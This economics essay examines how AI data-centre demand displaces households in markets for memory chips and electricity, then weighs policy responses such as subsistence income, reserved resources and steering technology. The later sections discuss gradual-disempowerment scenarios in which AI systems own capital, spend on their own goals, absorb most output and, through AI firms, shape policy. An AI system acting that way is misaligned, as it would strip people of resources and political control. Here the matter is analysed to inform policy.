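Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. One of them, Micron (2025), announced on 3 December that it would leave Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory business, but would keep supplying shops and other consumer sellers until February 2026. Micron said it was leaving because of demand from AI data centres, and that it wanted to improve supply to "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". The closure covers Crucial-branded products, but Micron also sells chips to companies that build phones and laptops.

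The production lines that make high-bandwidth memory for AI data centres also make standard DRAM (S&P Global, 2026), so making more of one means making less of the other. In January 2026, the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 55 to 60 percent that quarter (DRAMeXchange, *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26*, 2026). By late February it had raised its forecast to 90 to 95 percent (Evertiq, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue*, 2026). TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter. The last two forecasts together imply that prices tripled in half a year. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of one common chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in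 September 2026.

The memory industry's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, according to TechRadar, but the industry shipped only about 4 percent more memory. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent. If the 4 percent is also a change from a year earlier, the average price of memory rose about 4.5-fold.

Suppose consumer devices used 50 of every 100 units of memory before the shortage. If their use then fell by a fifth, to 40, while the total rose to 104, other buyers' use would have risen from 50 units to 64. At 4.5 times the old price, the memory in consumer devices would cost 180 instead of 50, so consumers would spend 3.6 times as much for a fifth less memory. The starting split is invented, and device makers may also have changed how much memory they put in each product, but the example shows how higher spending can buy less when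 supply barely grows.

DRAM manufacturers, as well as cloud companies, may be causing the high prices. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments and that industry sources expect supply from the largest of them to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over two to three quarters. The three dominant suppliers would have an obvious motive to restrict supply. But Han's sources are unnamed, and TrendForce expects supply to grow noticeably from 2026 to 2028. Restricted shipments could explain why prices are high for everyone, but not why consumers lost out to data centres.

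The evidence that manufacturers favoured data centres is stronger. According to DRAMeXchange, American cloud companies secured capacity in advance, which forced other buyers to accept higher prices. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July that the top makers were putting servers first and severely restricting the supply of consumer DRAM. Some of the demand for consumer DRAM also comes from storage and networking equipment for AI servers. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that makers of consumer electronics are struggling to absorb the cost.

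The human share of the whole American economy did not signal the memory shortage, which depended on who was bidding for memory. Anyone who publishes this share should also publish the human share of spending on a few critical inputs, such as memory, electricity and farmland.

The memory shortage also raises prices, so measured AI investment rises more than the number of machines. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, partly because of its price.

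Memory is scarce only until manufacturers add enough capacity. TrendForce's main forecast, reported in 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026), is that price rises will fade during 2027 and prices will fall in 2028. If cloud companies cut back sooner, prices could start falling in the last quarter of 2027. Households would then have faced about two years of high prices, which is unpleasant but temporary, unlike the loss of nine-tenths of their land.

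### Electricity bills

The effect of data centres on electricity bills is much less clear. American households paid an average of about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and about 17 cents in 2025. Prices in general rose by about a quarter over those years, which accounts for most of the increase.

The best evidence that data centres raise bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. Its territory includes northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated. PJM holds auctions to set how much power plants are paid to be available in a given year. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year and $329.17, the maximum allowed, for the year beginning in June 2026.

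The first of these jumps raised the total cost from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the auction without existing and expected data centres and attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to them. If households pay two-fifths of that and average 2.5 members, each household pays about $140 a year. PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, and old plants were closing while new ones waited to be connected to the grid.

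However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. They attributed price increases more to the cost of replacing poles and wires, protection against wildfires and storms, gas prices and some state policies.

Both findings can be right. Suppose a network costs 100 a year and delivers 100 units of electricity, or 1 per unit. A data centre that uses another 25 units and needs no new equipment lowers the cost to 0.80 a unit for everyone. If it needs equipment that adds 40 a year, the cost rises to 1.12 a unit. The comparison of states mostly covers years when grids had spare capacity, while PJM's auctions show what happens when a grid runs short. Low average prices in the past are therefore weak evidence about prices in a region where data centres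 are growing faster than power plants.

Households don't bid directly against data centres for most of their electricity. In much of the United States, regulators approve the rates and decide who pays for new power lines, which gives people some protection they lack when buying computer memory.

### What firms invent

A larger market gives firms more reason to invent things for it, but this effect is hard to measure because a good invention also creates its own market. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) avoided this problem by using changes in the number of Americans in each age group. People of different ages need different medicines, and the number of 50-year-olds depends mainly on births 50 years earlier, which drug companies can't influence.

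Acemoglu and Linn used surveys of drug spending and population data to estimate the potential market for 33 categories of drugs. They compared changes in these markets with the drugs that American regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew faster than the one for drugs that young people take. When a category's potential market was 1 percent larger, regulators approved about 6 percent more new drugs in it, including generic copies, and about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs.

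Later estimates are much lower. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) found that a market 1 percent larger brings only about 0.23 percent more new drugs. At that rate, tripling human spending on medicine would bring about 29 percent more new drugs. Acemoglu and Linn's figure for non-generic drugs would mean 81 times as many, which is not credible and shows the risk of applying estimates from modest changes to very large ones. There is good evidence that bigger markets attract invention, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

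Acemoglu and Linn's method also removes the effects of anything that changed all drug categories in the same year. Their result therefore shows that invention moves towards markets that grow relative to others, but not whether it would increase if every market grew together. This matters because research needs scarce people and equipment. Suppose 100 researchers divide their work in proportion to spending. If the human share of spending falls from 70 to 7 percent, the number working on things for people falls from 70 to 7, even if people spend three times as much as before. Total spending in this example has grown thirtyfold. If AI systems can also do research and the total number of researchers grows in proportion to spending, there are 3,000 researchers, of whom 210 work on things for people. AI could therefore let people with a small share get more inventions than before, unless a shortage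 of computing power holds research back.

Jaravel (2019), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, found that from 2004 to 2015 firms selling through American shops introduced more new products in the categories that richer households buy, where demand was growing faster. The new products brought more choice and competition, which held down prices. After adjusting for quality, inflation was about 0.65 percentage points a year lower for high-income households than for low-income ones, whose part of the market was shrinking.

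Over ten years, such a gap leaves a poor household about 6 percent worse off than a rich one whose income grew at the same rate. To test what caused the gap, Jaravel used population changes, much as Acemoglu and Linn had, and found that growing demand for a product brought more innovation and lower relative prices. His data cover ordinary retail goods, so they don't show what would happen if machines became the growing market. But they suggest that poorer people can fall behind without anyone refusing to serve them, and that the gap can arise within the human share of demand.

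### Leaving as a customer

A boycott threatens a firm only if the people taking part provide enough of its revenue. If a firm gets 60 percent of its revenue from households and a tenth of them leave, it loses 6 percent of its revenue. A firm that gets 5 percent from households would lose 0.5 percent. Even if every household left, the second firm would lose only 5 percent, which is less than the first loses when a tenth leave.

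The effect on profit is larger. Suppose each firm has revenue of $100 and profit of $10, and saves 60 cents in costs for every dollar of lost sales. Profit falls by 24 percent at the firm that relies on households and by 2 percent at the other. Nvidia, which now earns little from products a household might buy, is close to the second firm.

Most boycotts don't get a tenth of customers to leave for long. In 2020, some Americans called for a boycott of the food company Goya because its chief executive had praised President Trump, while his supporters urged people to buy more. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) found in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* that Goya's sales rose 22 percent and returned to normal within three weeks.

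The 2023 boycott of Bud Light, which followed a promotion with a transgender influencer, was unusually effective. The same researchers found that sales over the next three months were about 28 percent lower than in the same period of earlier years. Drinkers could switch easily because similar beers were on the same shelf at about the same price. The boycotters were a large part of Bud Light's market but a small part of the total market of its owner, AB InBev. In the second quarter, the company's revenue fell by 10.5 percent in the United States but grew by about 7 percent worldwide.

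A boycott can also work without doing much damage to revenue. In 2011, Israelis used Facebook to organise a boycott of cottage cheese after steep price increases. *Consumers' Activism* (Hendel, Lach and Spiegel, 2017) estimated that demand at the start would have been 30 percent higher without the boycott. Prices fell at once and were still low six years later. They were lower than customers' behaviour alone could explain, which suggests that the dairies also feared new price controls and lawsuits. The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that a minority won concessions and that media attention was an important part of their influence.

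This is encouraging for people whose purchases make up a small share of a firm's revenue, but only if the firm has something to lose besides that revenue. A company that sells to machines may care little about its public reputation, though it still has to obey the law.

People could also put pressure on a supplier through the firms that buy from it. In the lower of the two invented cases for Nvidia's data-centre chips, 31 percent of the product eventually serves people. If a tenth of people refused everything made with those chips, they would affect about 3 percent of that business. They would first have to find out which products use the chips. A shopping agent could check every purchase, which might make boycotts easier to join and to keep up, though an agent supplied by the shop would have less reason to help.

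### Profitable customers, owners and voters

The best answer to most of these worries is that firms can want people's money without depending on it. A manufacturer that earns 95 percent of its revenue from data centres will still make radios if radios are profitable. People also have power as shareholders and voters, so they have more leverage than their spending alone gives them.

The claim about profitable customers holds for goods whose supply can grow, because high prices in a neglected market eventually attract a supplier. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, for example, reports that as prices for standard memory rose, some manufacturers moved capacity back to it from high-bandwidth memory. But much of that standard memory also goes into servers, so the shift is weak evidence that households benefited.

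Being a profitable customer does not guarantee supply while capacity is short. Nothing in Micron's announcement suggests that Crucial was losing money, and Micron said other customers needed the supply. A firm with limited capacity serves its most profitable customers first. Land and other fixed resources are always scarce, so being a profitable customer may never be enough to get them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to capital, which people own. If they do earn wages, competition from new AI systems could push those wages down to the cost of running them. If competition doesn't do this, governments could tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. The notes concede that only a small fraction of people would own much capital, and they treat extreme concentration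 of power as much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone.

This is a good reply to the claim that all people will lose control, but it offers little to the great majority of households, who own few shares or none. For them, the argument depends almost entirely on voting.

Votes, unlike money, don't lose power when machines spend more. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered new data centres in one utility's territory to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. A household using a thousandth of a data centre's electricity could never have won those terms as a customer.

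Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will stay so responsive. They argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, while AI firms can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy. Today's governments need taxes from workers, so past experience of democracy is an uncertain guide to how a state without that need would behave. According to the notes, people should have time to respond because the change would be gradual. That is more reassuring for electricity tariffs, which a regulator can rewrite in a year, than for ownership, since a yearly transfer of capital could take decades to build up.

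### Korinek's three options

Korinek thinks the danger to people comes from scarcity of resources that nobody can produce more of, and he lists three responses. Governments could give people a subsistence income, reserve some resources for them, or steer technology in directions that help them.

In Korinek's general model, growing machine productivity eventually drives human wages and the human population towards zero unless people keep all the property, AI systems have no use for the resources that go into human goods, or AI systems need something that only human labour can make. He proves this for populations that grow or shrink with what they absorb, so the result is more useful as a guide to what protects people than as a forecast.

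**A subsistence income** is the simplest option to run, and it is enough to get people served when goods are plentiful, but the price of necessities can rise faster than the payment. Suppose machines do 93 percent of the spending, and each year the things they buy get 5 percent cheaper while the things people buy get 3 percent more expensive. A price index for the whole economy then falls by about 4.4 percent a year. After ten years, a payment of 100 tied to that index has fallen to about 64, and the goods it once bought cost 134, so people can afford less than half as much. The payment should therefore follow the prices of what poor households buy, with food, rent and heating at their full weight.

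Someone also has to pay for it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour taxing human consumption while people still do most of the consuming. That stops working if AI systems own the capital and use most of the output themselves, so they model a tax on the AI's capital instead. The AI first spends part of its resources on its own goals, and the government taxes the rest. With logarithmic utility, the best tax rate for people is

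τ = 1 − β

where β is how much people value consumption next year compared with the same consumption this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. Suppose capital of 100 becomes 120 after the AI's own spending. People get 4.8, and 115.2 remains to grow. The rate looks small, but it falls on the capital as well as its return, so it takes about a quarter of the year's growth. If people are less willing to accept uneven consumption over time, Korinek and Lockwood's own example gives a rate of about 11 percent, which would provide about 13.

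The model doesn't address whether a government could collect such a tax from an entity that owns everything, which is the hardest part. A tax on fixed resources would be easier to defend, because land can't move abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. In the earlier example, users pay 300 a year for land. If firms own it all and would have spent that money on machines, a 50 percent tax would give people another 150. Their share of total spending, and of the land, would rise from 7 to 12 percent.

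**Reserving resources for people** is the best protection for necessities, because it works however much machines spend. If the law keeps 30 of the 100 units of land for human use, people have 30 units instead of 7. They spend 21 on land, so they pay 0.70 a unit, while machines pay about 4 a unit for the rest. Anyone short of cash would be tempted to sell their land to a machine, which is presumably why Korinek speaks of restricted property rights. A right that people can sell gives them money now but won't keep the land available to their children.

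Resources reserved for a group are secure only while the government protects them. From 1887, the United States divided much of the land on Native American reservations into private plots and opened land it called surplus to settlers. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, through sales, government takings and other losses.

Governments also have to reserve the right resource. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the hardware that AI needs, such as computing equipment and robots, to be the slowest-growing input and most income to go to its owners. They survey policies that include state-issued computing power and permits for robots, and they favour giving everyone capital or a basic income that rises with capital income. Korinek worries more about land and energy. The disagreement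 matters because factories can make more chips, so a share of computing power would do more to protect people's income than their access to food. A sensible policy would reserve enough land, water and electricity for necessities and use money for the rest.

**Steering technology** could keep people useful, and it is the only one of the three options that preserves their bargaining power as workers. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of jobs, with AI assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. This difference may not last, because an assistant that can explain every step of a repair may need only a robot arm to do the repair itself, and employers would have good reason to buy one.

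Steering is more promising when it reduces people's need for scarce resources. Suppose better farming methods cut land's share of the cost of food from 20 percent to 10. By the formula for replaceable land, people in the earlier example can then buy 2.1 times as much food as before, rather than 1.5 times, even without any added benefit from cheaper production. They keep that gain even if their share of total spending never recovers.

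Governments can encourage such inventions by promising to buy them. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and more than 150 million children received them over the next decade or so. Companies had already developed much of the technology, so the programme is better evidence that guaranteed spending gets products to people than that it produces new inventions. To encourage research that has barely begun, a government would need to commit the money much earlier and accept that some of it may buy nothing.
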